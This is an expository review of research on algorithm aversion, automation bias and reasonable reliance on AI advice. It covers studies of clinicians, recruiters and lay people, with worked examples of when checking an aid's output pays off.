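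A participant might defend the choice by saying that a person, unlike a formula, learns from mistakes. Grove and Meehl had already called this a double standard, since a statistician can also correct a formula by studying its errors. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Goldberg's 861 trials.

However, the experiment tested an all-or-nothing choice, which differs from deciding how much weight to give a score in each case. Dietvorst's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly, so part of what they dislike may be the loss of control. The follow-up also cites Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms. Many of the firms did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made smaller or fewer errors, though they may also be better run in other ways.

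### When people prefer the algorithm

Four years later an equally well-known paper, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), reported the opposite preference. In six experiments, lay people followed advice more closely if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for estimates about an image, forecasts of how popular songs would become and predictions of romantic attraction.

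The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other researchers often cite it as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general. The papers also make different comparisons, and algorithm appreciation weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's.

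Someone can prefer algorithms to other people and still rely on algorithms too little. If the best weight on an adviser's estimate is 0.8, a person who gives 0.3 to human advice and 0.45 to an algorithm shows algorithm appreciation but gives both much too little weight. The claim that people defer too little is mainly about how they weigh an algorithm's estimate against their own.

Logg and colleagues report that professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and that this reduced their accuracy. The professionals may have been confident in their own judgement and inclined to discount advice from any source, rather than averse to algorithms in particular. The loss of accuracy is the same either way, and it matters because decision aids are usually meant for professionals.

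*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies, found that people prefer AI to humans if they think both that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task does not require attention to what is unique about a person. If either condition fails, people prefer humans, by half a standard deviation on average. Guessing the number of people in a photograph plausibly meets both conditions. Choosing a treatment for a patient may fail the second, even if the patient accepts that the software is more accurate.

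The first condition is sensible as long as people's beliefs about capability are true. The second is the old objection that statistics describe groups and cannot settle an individual case. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice of two revolvers. One has a single bullet in its six chambers and the other has five. The prisoner is unique and will play only once, but would be foolish to ignore the odds. A demand for personal attention justifies overriding a score only if that attention reveals facts that predict the outcome.

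Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour. Surveys that ask people whether they trust AI may therefore overstate how far they would follow it. MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents the meta-analysis as an attempt to reconcile the papers of 2015 and 2019, but other work suggests that the average preference either way is weak. Li's meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, found only a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divided about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings. Many shifted towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not change their minds.

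Some experiments find neither aversion nor appreciation. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. When a moral adviser gave reasons for pushing the stranger, 75 percent approved, compared with 18 percent when the adviser gave reasons against it. The figures were 70 and 27 percent when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, and the differences between the two sources were not statistically significant. The dilemma has no agreed answer, so the experiment cannot show whether people followed either source too much.

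### When the pair does worse than its better member

If people used algorithms well, a person with an algorithm should usually do at least as well as the person or the algorithm alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a 2021 review by Hemmer and others of 53 articles that measured the performance of the person alone, the algorithm alone and the person with the algorithm's help. The assisted person did best in only 16 of them.

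That record is disappointing, but it does not show that assistance made people perform worse. If all three arrangements were equally good, the assisted person would come first in about 18 of the 53 by chance. A person can also improve greatly with assistance and still do worse than a very accurate algorithm.

The count also doesn't show whether people deferred too little or too much. In the earlier example with independent errors, the person is right 80 percent of the time and the aid 90 percent. If the person follows the aid in a random half of their disagreements, the pair will be right 85 percent of the time, five points below the aid alone, so the person has deferred too little. If the person is instead right 90 percent of the time and the aid 80 percent, the same habit again produces 85 percent, but this is five points below the person alone, so the person has deferred too much.

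A review therefore needs to record whether the person or the AI was better alone. A larger 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did so, and found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone, but better than the person when the person was. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating content.

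When the AI was better than people at a task, people working with it did worse than the AI alone. This fits the view that people defer too little, since their overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected. But they may have overridden the AI about as often as an ideal user would, and chosen the wrong cases. Working with the AI produced gains when people were better at the task than the AI, which favours this second explanation, because someone who knows a task well is better placed to recognise bad advice.

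McLaughlin and Spiess write the expected loss from assisted decisions as the loss from always following the algorithm plus whatever people add or remove by departing from it. Meehl's successors predict that departures usually add to the loss. McLaughlin and Spiess say that people's use of recommendations was "noisy and biased" in many of the 53 articles, which fits that prediction but does not specify the direction of the bias.

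In an online experiment, participants each made 25 hiring decisions with recommendations from one of several algorithms. An algorithm built to pick the best applicants helped less than algorithms built to complement participants' own judgement. The most successful one was designed on the assumption that people would follow a recommendation only when they were unsure. Participants who used it made better decisions than both unassisted participants and the best algorithm working alone.

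## The view that people rely on advice about as much as is reasonable

It is sensible for people with limited time to follow a recommendation only when unsure, as the most successful algorithm in the hiring experiment required. Some economists and engineers think that much of what psychologists call automation bias is similarly sensible. People skip checks that take more effort than they are worth, and they follow advice when others would blame them for ignoring it. An experimenter who counts only errors leaves out the effort people saved, the blame they avoided and the limits of what they could have known.

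### How often an operator should check

In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that their colleagues were inferring "complacency" from missed malfunctions. Someone watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, and so will miss some brief faults even with the best possible schedule. To call an operator complacent, a researcher must work out how often the operator should look, given how often each instrument fails and how serious a miss would be, and then show that the operator looked less often. An operator who looks more often than that is too sceptical, and neglects other work.

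Skitka's students still did badly by this standard, because checking less often did not improve their tracking. Other evidence of complacency is weaker. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. Judged against that calculation, people in an earlier experiment who had consistently reliable automation did monitor inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

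Whether a single check is worth making depends on four quantities. It pays if

error rate × chance of catching the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose a clerk reviews insurance claims after software has coded them. The software miscodes one claim in 50, the clerk would catch four errors in five, and each error that gets through costs the insurer £200. Checking a claim therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × £200 = £3.20. Each check takes six minutes of the clerk's time at £30 an hour, so it costs £3.00 and is just worth making. The insurer then buys software that makes half as many errors. A check now saves £1.60 on average but still costs £3.00, so the clerk should stop checking the claims.

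| Per 1,000 claims | Errors that get through | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, clerk checks everything | 4 | £800 | £3,000 | £3,800 |
| New software, clerk checks everything | 2 | £400 | £3,000 | £3,400 |
| New software, clerk checks nothing | 10 | £2,000 | £0 | £2,000 |

More errors get through with the better software, and the insurer is £1,800 better off. (If the clerk sometimes changes a right answer to a wrong one, the cost of those mistakes also counts against checking.)

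The same calculation leads to a different conclusion for the pilots who shut down a healthy engine in Mosier's simulator. Looking at a few other indicators takes seconds, and losing an engine unnecessarily is dangerous, so in a real aircraft checking would be worthwhile even if the warning system were very rarely wrong.

### Less effort with a better aid

Dell'Acqua formalised this reasoning in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good enough, and an AI gives her the probability that the candidate is. She can decide on that basis or make an effort that reveals the truth but reduces her payoff by C. A right decision is worth 1, so the effort is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake without it is greater than C. If C is 0.1, she will investigate a candidate who is 85 percent likely to be good. She will accept without investigation any candidate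 who is 95 percent likely to be good, and will be wrong about one in 20 of them.

If she starts out unsure about the candidates, she investigates all of them when the AI is useless, and makes no mistakes. She also makes none when the AI is perfect. An AI between these extremes makes her confident enough to stop investigating some candidates, but it is wrong about a few of them. Her accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

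This result depends on how much effort checking takes. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, assume that settling a small doubt takes less effort than settling a large one. They prove that, under this assumption, advice never makes a rational person's decisions worse on average if there are only two possibilities, such as a good candidate and a bad one. Dell'Acqua's recruiter would need the same effort, C, to settle any doubt, so she leaves small doubts unresolved.

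With three or more possibilities, advice can do harm even under the assumptions of Chen and colleagues. In their example, a patient may be severely ill, may be at low risk, or may have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor would investigate before deciding. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to decide without investigating, even though the investigation would have improved the decision. The doctor is still acting rationally, because skipping the investigation saves effort, which the measure of decision quality leaves out.

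Dell'Acqua tested his model with 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired at their usual rates. Each judged 44 résumés for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75, 85 or almost 100 percent of the time, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. They practised on 12 résumés with feedback, then could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on the other 32.

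| Approximate average, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Almost perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

As the model predicts, recruiters followed the 85 percent AI more often than the 75 percent AI and spent less time on each résumé. The evidence is weaker for Dell'Acqua's best-known conclusion, that the worse AI led to better decisions. The difference in correct decisions was about one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The model also implies that recruiters without an AI should work hardest, but they spent about as long on each résumé as those with the 85 percent AI.

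The results also count against the claim that people rely on advice reasonably. Recruiters with the 85 percent accurate AI were right 74 percent of the time, but would have been right 85 percent of the time, with no effort, if they had copied every recommendation. These averages imply that when they rejected its advice, the AI was right about 70 percent of the time. Recruiters with the almost perfect AI rejected 15 percent of its recommendations, although they had been told it was more than 99 percent accurate. Saving effort cannot explain these overrides, since following the AI's advice was easier and would have earned a larger bonus.

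### When disagreeing takes more work

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, directly varied how much work it took to disagree with the AI. They asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. All participants marked figures as right or wrong, and half also had to supply the correct value for any they marked wrong.

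The extra work of having to supply a value made participants mark fewer of the AI's figures as wrong. They let more errors through, which Beck and colleagues see as evidence of mental shortcuts, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. They were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for those who didn't have to supply a value, and a fuller analysis found no difference in accuracy.

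Participants caught 82 percent of the errors that involved a misspelt or invented number, but only 31 percent of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People have less reason to look for errors if they would miss most of them anyway. This view would suggest that incentives matter more than they did here. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, though the bonus was only £0.75 and most participants could expect not to win it.

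People may be more motivated in their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task that matched their real work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

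Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no incentive to review advice properly do as little as they can. Expertise could also explain the pattern, because experts are more likely to catch an error when they check. There are too few studies to separate the two explanations.

Time pressure should also make people follow advice more, because it leaves them less time to check it. The evidence is mixed. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, cite work by Snyder and others in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure did not change how often pathologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, though it did make their estimates less accurate.

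### Who takes the blame

People may also follow a recommendation to protect themselves. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) describes a decision-maker who faces an extra personal penalty for a mistake only if it went against the algorithm's advice.

Suppose a needless test costs a hospital 1 unit and a missed disease costs it 19. A doctor who shares the hospital's aims should order the test if the patient's risk is above 1 / (1 + 19) = 5 percent. Now suppose software recommends the test. If the doctor skips it and the patient turns out to be ill, an inquiry will cost the doctor another 20 units. The doctor's threshold therefore falls to 1 / (1 + 19 + 20) = 2.5 percent. A doctor who has examined the patient, taken the recommendation into account and put the risk at 4 percent will order the test, although the hospital would be better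 off without it.

The doctor has neither overrated the software nor failed to look at the patient, although the behaviour looks like automation bias from outside. Training doctors to be more sceptical would therefore not help. The hospital could instead change what happens after a mistake, or change the software. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the software should recommend the test less often if doctors are reluctant to overrule it, and that in some cases it should give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The doctor can then act on the examination findings without fear of the extra penalty. The same reasoning could apply to a judge who hesitates to release a defendant against a recommendation.

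This argument is theoretical and does not show how large such penalties are in practice. An employer could also punish people for following bad advice, which would give them a reason to override recommendations too often. McLaughlin and Spiess also offer a psychological version, in which people take the recommendation as a reference point and feel a mistake made by departing from it as an especially painful loss. That kind of deference is harder to call reasonable, because the decision-maker faces no outside penalty.

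### How to measure reasonable reliance

Guo and colleagues use four scores to distinguish reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too seldom, from discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. R₀ and R are their lower and upper benchmarks, and B is the person's actual result with the AI. Rₘ is the result of an ideal user who must follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the person did, but who picks the best cases for doing so.

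The losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Dividing each by R − R₀ expresses it as a share of the most anyone could gain by combining the person's judgement with the AI's. In the earlier example, where the aid is right 90 percent of the time and the person has a useful clue, R₀ is 90 and R is 93.

| | Share of disagreements in which the person follows the aid | B | Rₘ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
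|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides the aid when the clue appears | 65% | 93 | 93 | 0 | 0 |
| Never overrides | 100% | 90 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| Overrides equally often, but at random | 65% | 86.5 | 93 | 0 | 2.2 |

The person who overrides advice at random has no reliance loss but still loses more than twice what the clue could have added. The participants who answered law-school admission questions showed a milder version of this pattern. People may therefore rely on advice about as much as they should and still choose badly when to follow it.

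Some of the loss may occur even after people have understood the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting rearrest and found that participants with an AI did better than unaided people when they had to state a probability, but not when they had to answer yes or no.

These calculations assume that attention takes the ideal user no effort, so they count it as a loss when real users sensibly save effort. The clerk who stopped checking would score worse than one who checked every claim at a cost of £3,000. The benchmark can also be too demanding when every case is unique, as with written texts, because a calculation from past data may credit the ideal user with hindsight. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together, which avoids this problem, and reached the same conclusions.

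### Whether people know the error rate

The main objection to this view is that a reasonable rate of checking depends on the aid's error rate, which people may not know and can learn only slowly when the aid is good. The clerk should check claims if the software miscodes 2 percent of them, but not if it miscodes 1 percent. If the clerk checks 100 claims, the chance of finding no errors is about 45 percent with the better software and 20 percent with the worse, so even 100 clean checks are weak evidence about which one the insurer has bought. A clerk who then stops checking gets no further evidence.

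Beck and colleagues tested how people respond to early evidence by making the first three figures all wrong for half their participants and all right for the other half. This made no clear difference to how participants treated the next seven. Some may not have noticed the early errors, but in that case they could not have learned from them.

Participants' general attitude to AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier, predicted their behaviour better. Those who liked AI let more errors through, and sceptics were more accurate. This is little evidence that scepticism helps in general, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a system that was right 95 percent of the time, the same attitude might have lowered the sceptics' accuracy. Still, the result suggests that people bring a fixed level of trust to a new system and are slow to adjust it.

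A defender of this view can answer that people who don't know the error rate have to guess, and that a reasonable guess can be wrong. This answer makes people reasonable but not well-informed, and it doesn't explain the behaviour of Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who knew how accurate their AI was and had practised with it.

Other experiments also suggest that people leave much of the information in an AI's predictions unused. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures how much of the available information about the right answer a set of decisions contains. In one experiment, the AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of it and people's unaided decisions about 15 percent. The decisions people made after seeing the AI's predictions contained about 30 percent, less than half of what they would have had by copying the AI. Work by Balakrishnan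 and others, cited by Schechtman and colleagues, suggests one reason is that people tend to mix their own judgement with the algorithm's, and so give the algorithm too much weight when they know something valuable and too little when they don't.

Professionals at work may do better. Schechtman and colleagues studied advisers at Georgia State University who used an algorithm that flagged at-risk students. They estimate that in two-thirds of interventions, the advisers plausibly chose the right students using knowledge the algorithm lacked, such as a student's money troubles. They acknowledge that their statistical test can detect signs of such expertise but cannot prove it.

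### The facts on which the three views differ

The same number of commission errors is compatible with all three views, which differ on what would happen if people overrode advice slightly more or less often. If people defer too much, they accept some advice they had good grounds to reject, and a few more overrides in doubtful cases would improve their decisions. If they defer too little, many of their overrides do more harm than good. If they rely on advice about as much as is reasonable, the overrides they were least sure of should do roughly as much good as harm. The average effect of overrides is a poor guide to this, because a person may make several excellent overrides and then several careless ones.

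The views also imply different responses to experience. Anyone should check less after a long run of good advice, but people may cut back further than the record justifies, and may then avoid the aid for too long after a visible mistake. To tell whether they do, researchers need to know the aid's true error rate, what its users believe that rate to be, and how far the users' errors overlap with the aid's.

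How much reliance is reasonable also depends on working conditions. Checking advice may take seconds or hours, and the person checking may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. An experiment with online volunteers cannot establish how often a radiologist or pathologist would catch an AI's error, or how much time and effort it would take them to try.

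## How often professionals follow wrong advice from AI

Researchers have given wrong AI advice to radiologists, pathologists, family doctors and nurses, and counted how often these professionals followed it. Interpreting such a count requires knowing how accurate people are when the AI is right, when it is wrong, and when they have no AI. Several experiments have no figure for accuracy without AI, so we can't tell how much harm the wrong advice did.

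### A simulated AI for mammograms

In a much-cited 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where low categories mean benign and high ones point to cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI, but no AI was involved. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

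*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The last column below combines the two figures, assuming both come from the 40 test mammograms.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Implied accuracy over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
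| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

In *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the advice was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The 60-point difference combines any benefit from right advice with any harm from wrong advice. The experiment can't separate the two because every mammogram came with a suggestion. If these radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice added 30 points and wrong advice took away 30.

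The figures are better evidence of how well radiologists could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists chose the suggested category 80 percent of the time when it was right and at most about 80 percent of the time when it was wrong. The second figure is an upper limit because some of their wrong ratings may also have differed from the suggestion. For very experienced radiologists, the figures are 82 percent and at most 55 percent. Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 percent of the time, more often than the inexperienced radiologists and about as often as the very experienced ones. The inexperienced group lost accuracy both by accepting wrong suggestions and by rejecting a fifth of the right ones.

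### Cancers that the AI missed

A more recent mammography study did compare readers' performance with and without AI prompts. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations both ways while a device tracked their eyes. Sánchez reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. These misses are omission errors, and the unaided figure shows that the readers could have avoided many of them.

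According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them. Manzey and colleagues found a similar withdrawal of attention in their space-capsule experiments.

As with the factory alarm described earlier, paying less attention to an unmarked scan is partly reasonable, because few such scans contain a cancer. The researchers filled this test set with the AI's failures, so a reader who has learned to spend less time on unmarked scans will do badly on it. The study shows that a missing prompt can change where readers look, but the 32-point fall is a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary screening.

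### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI has not necessarily followed it, because the same misleading symptoms can fool both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to measure this. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them, but showed its suggested diagnoses to the doctor in only 140. In the other 120 it worked in the background. (The company that makes the assistant is among the authors' affiliations.)

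The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. The table gives the share in which the doctor's first diagnosis agreed with that suggestion.

| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 64% (47 of 73) | 82% (73 of 89) |
| AI wrong | 40% (19 of 47) | 57% (29 of 51) |

Doctors who saw a wrong suggestion reached the same diagnosis in 57 percent of cases, compared with 40 percent for doctors from whom the suggestion was hidden. Seeing the suggestion can therefore account for only about 17 percentage points, and a difference of that size could be due to chance in a study this small.

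Showing doctors the suggestion raised their agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The doctors showed no sign that they could tell good suggestions from bad, but they still benefited because the assistant was right more often than not. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the share of consultations in which at least one of their three diagnoses was correct rose from 62 to 75 percent. The improvement in their first diagnosis was smaller and inconclusive.

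The 40 percent is also a sign that doctors and the AI tend to make the same errors, so a doctor who treats the AI's agreement as an independent second opinion risks the correlation neglect described earlier.

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions if they wished. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. This group reasoned less accurately than the group whose suggestions had no inserted errors. (Sánchez counts 44 physicians, while the trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50.)

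The trial is good evidence that flawed advice leads to worse decisions than sound advice, even among physicians who know about AI and are free to ignore it. Like the 2023 mammography experiment, it had no group without advice. Part of the difference could therefore come from the first group not getting sound advice on three cases, rather than from the errors it adopted. The trial also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it.

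### Pathologists and a working AI

In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The estimates came from a real AI, which detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

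An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level a sample needs for one kind of genetic test. By this standard, the experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29 times. Yet the average gap between their estimates and the true percentage fell from about 14 points to 12.

The two results are compatible because an estimate can become more accurate and still move to the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose the true figure is 26 percent, and an expert first estimates 40, then sees an AI estimate of 20 and settles on 24. The error has shrunk from 14 points to two, but the answer has changed from right to wrong. Such near misses cannot explain most of the 38 cases, however, because the final estimates in those cases were off by 24 points on average.

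Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people are inconsistent when they judge the same image twice. No group made its second estimate without help. With such a group, researchers could subtract the changes that happen anyway, much as the Madrid study did with its hidden suggestions.

### How accurate an AI must be to help

Wrong advice can reduce accuracy even when advice as a whole improves it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) report figures for both effects in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones to look for fractures in three X-ray examinations each, drawn at random from a set of 21. Participants gave an answer, saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, and then saw the AI's yes/no diagnosis with its percentage confidence. The AI had done well on its original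 test images but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations (57 percent).

If advice raises accuracy by one amount when the AI is right and lowers it by another when the AI is wrong, the two effects cancel out when

AI accuracy × gain = (1 − AI accuracy) × loss

Solving for the AI's accuracy gives

break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss)

For all participants, this is 4.8 / (13.4 + 4.8), or about 26 percent.

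| | AI right: accuracy before and after advice | AI wrong: accuracy before and after advice | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 44.3% → 57.3% (+13.0) | 59.0% → 49.4% (−9.6) | 42% |
| Qualified radiographers | 50.5% → 65.2% (+14.7) | 68.6% → 64.3% (−4.3) | 23% |
| All participants | 49.2% → 62.6% (+13.4) | 62.3% → 57.5% (−4.8) | 26% |

These figures imply a net gain of 5.6 points for the whole group at the AI's actual accuracy of 57 percent, and 11.6 points if the AI had been right 90 percent of the time.

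The break-even point of 26 percent is lower than the accuracy of a coin toss on a yes/no question, partly because the participants and the AI tended to go wrong on different examinations. Before they saw any advice, participants were right less often on the examinations that the AI got right than on those it got wrong, so there were many errors for correct advice to fix. An equally accurate AI that went wrong on the same examinations as its users would help them less.

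The calculation assumes that the gain and the loss stay the same as the AI's accuracy changes, but they probably would not. People would soon stop listening to an AI that was right a quarter of the time, and they might check a very good one so rarely that each of its errors did more damage. If users lost 30 points instead of 4.8 when a 90 percent accurate AI was wrong, and still gained 13.4 when it was right, the net gain would still be about nine points, but the break-even accuracy would rise to 69 percent.

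It also treats all errors as equally bad. The students became 10.1 points more accurate on the 12 examinations without a fracture and 3.4 points less accurate on the nine with one, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more fractures. Overall, the advice did more harm than good if missing a fracture is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, which could well be true in an emergency department.

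These figures are rough. Many participants looked at the X-rays on a phone, and their unaided accuracy was only 52 percent. Rainey and colleagues found a statistically significant change when the AI was right but not when it was wrong, so the true loss from wrong advice could be larger than 4.8 points or close to zero. The exact break-even points are therefore less informative than the general result that an AI's wrong advice can regularly lead users to errors while the AI still improves their decisions overall.

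### The effect of expertise

Students lost about twice as much accuracy as qualified radiographers when the AI was wrong. Other studies found similar differences, but measured them in different ways.

| Task and measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms: right rating despite a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| X-rays: loss of accuracy after wrong advice | 9.6 points | 4.3 points |
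| Brain scans: fall in "unremarkable" ratings after a false alarm | 40 points | 0 points |
| Autism: right decision despite a wrong suggestion | 0% | 66.7% |
| Tutoring: wrong decision when the AI was wrong | 75.5% | 66.0% |

Most of these comparisons don't separate two possible advantages of experience. Experts may be harder to mislead, but they may also be better at the task, and so get more of the difficult cases right even if advice influences them as much as anyone else. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does separate the two. Nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Ten of the AI's marks were false alarms.

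Without the AI, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63 percent of those ten scans as unremarkable. With it, the figure fell to 23 percent for inexperienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced ones. Since both groups started from the same level, greater skill without AI cannot explain the difference. But each group had only three readers, and a reader who becomes slightly more suspicious after an alarm has not necessarily made a mistake.

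The autism figures come from an even smaller sample. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 21 clinicians each assess four real case files, two of which came with an AI that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. The published percentages imply that only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, four by trainees and six by trained clinicians. The trainees got none of their four right. Across all participants, accuracy was 57 percent with the AI and 67 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

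Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with lay people on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong, tutors made the same mistake two-thirds of the time, less often than lay people did. A control group without AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, so the suggestions caused some of the mistakes.

More experienced people could do better because they recognise bad advice or because they pay less attention to all advice. The qualified radiographers seem to have recognised it, since they lost less than students from wrong advice and also gained slightly more from right advice. Among the pathologists, those with more experience moved less towards the AI's estimate in general. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, those with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five,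 after adjustment for confidence. Giving less weight to advice is sensible for someone whose own estimates are better, but that person also benefits less when the AI is right.

### Why the rates vary so much

In the pathology experiment, the rate of automation bias was 7 percent, within the range of 6 to 11 percent found in earlier medical studies. Other experiments found rates of 50 percent or more. Much of the gap arises because researchers use different denominators. The 7 percent is 38 errors out of all 560 assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

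The experiment on ear diseases described earlier shows how much this choice matters. Wrong advice led clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis 13 times, or in 1 percent of all 1,300 assessments. But they rejected wrong advice and ended up with the correct diagnosis only 33 times. If their first diagnosis was correct in all 33 of those cases, then wrong advice contradicted a correct diagnosis 46 times, and clinicians abandoned it in 28 percent of them.

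*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) reports measures of this second kind for 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they correct when the AI is right. With both measures, a researcher can tell whether clinicians who resist wrong advice do so only because they resist all advice.

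Studies also differ in how they score errors. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, groups BI-RADS categories by what should happen to the patient, so confusing two benign categories does not count as an error. A rule that requires the exact category will count more errors, some of which would not change a patient's care.

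Advice can help more on difficult cases. In Madrid, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by eight on the easiest. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined hard cases as those on which the unaided doctors had done badly. Some of those doctors were probably just unlucky, so a second group would have done better on the same cases even without the AI.

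The way the AI presents its advice can matter as much as whether it is right. On X-rays that showed a fracture, seeing only the AI's heatmap lowered radiographers' and students' accuracy from 66 to 58 percent. When they were then shown the AI's diagnosis, accuracy rose to 72 percent. A heatmap marks the areas of the image that influenced the AI's diagnosis but doesn't state the diagnosis, so users had to guess it, and some may have guessed wrong.

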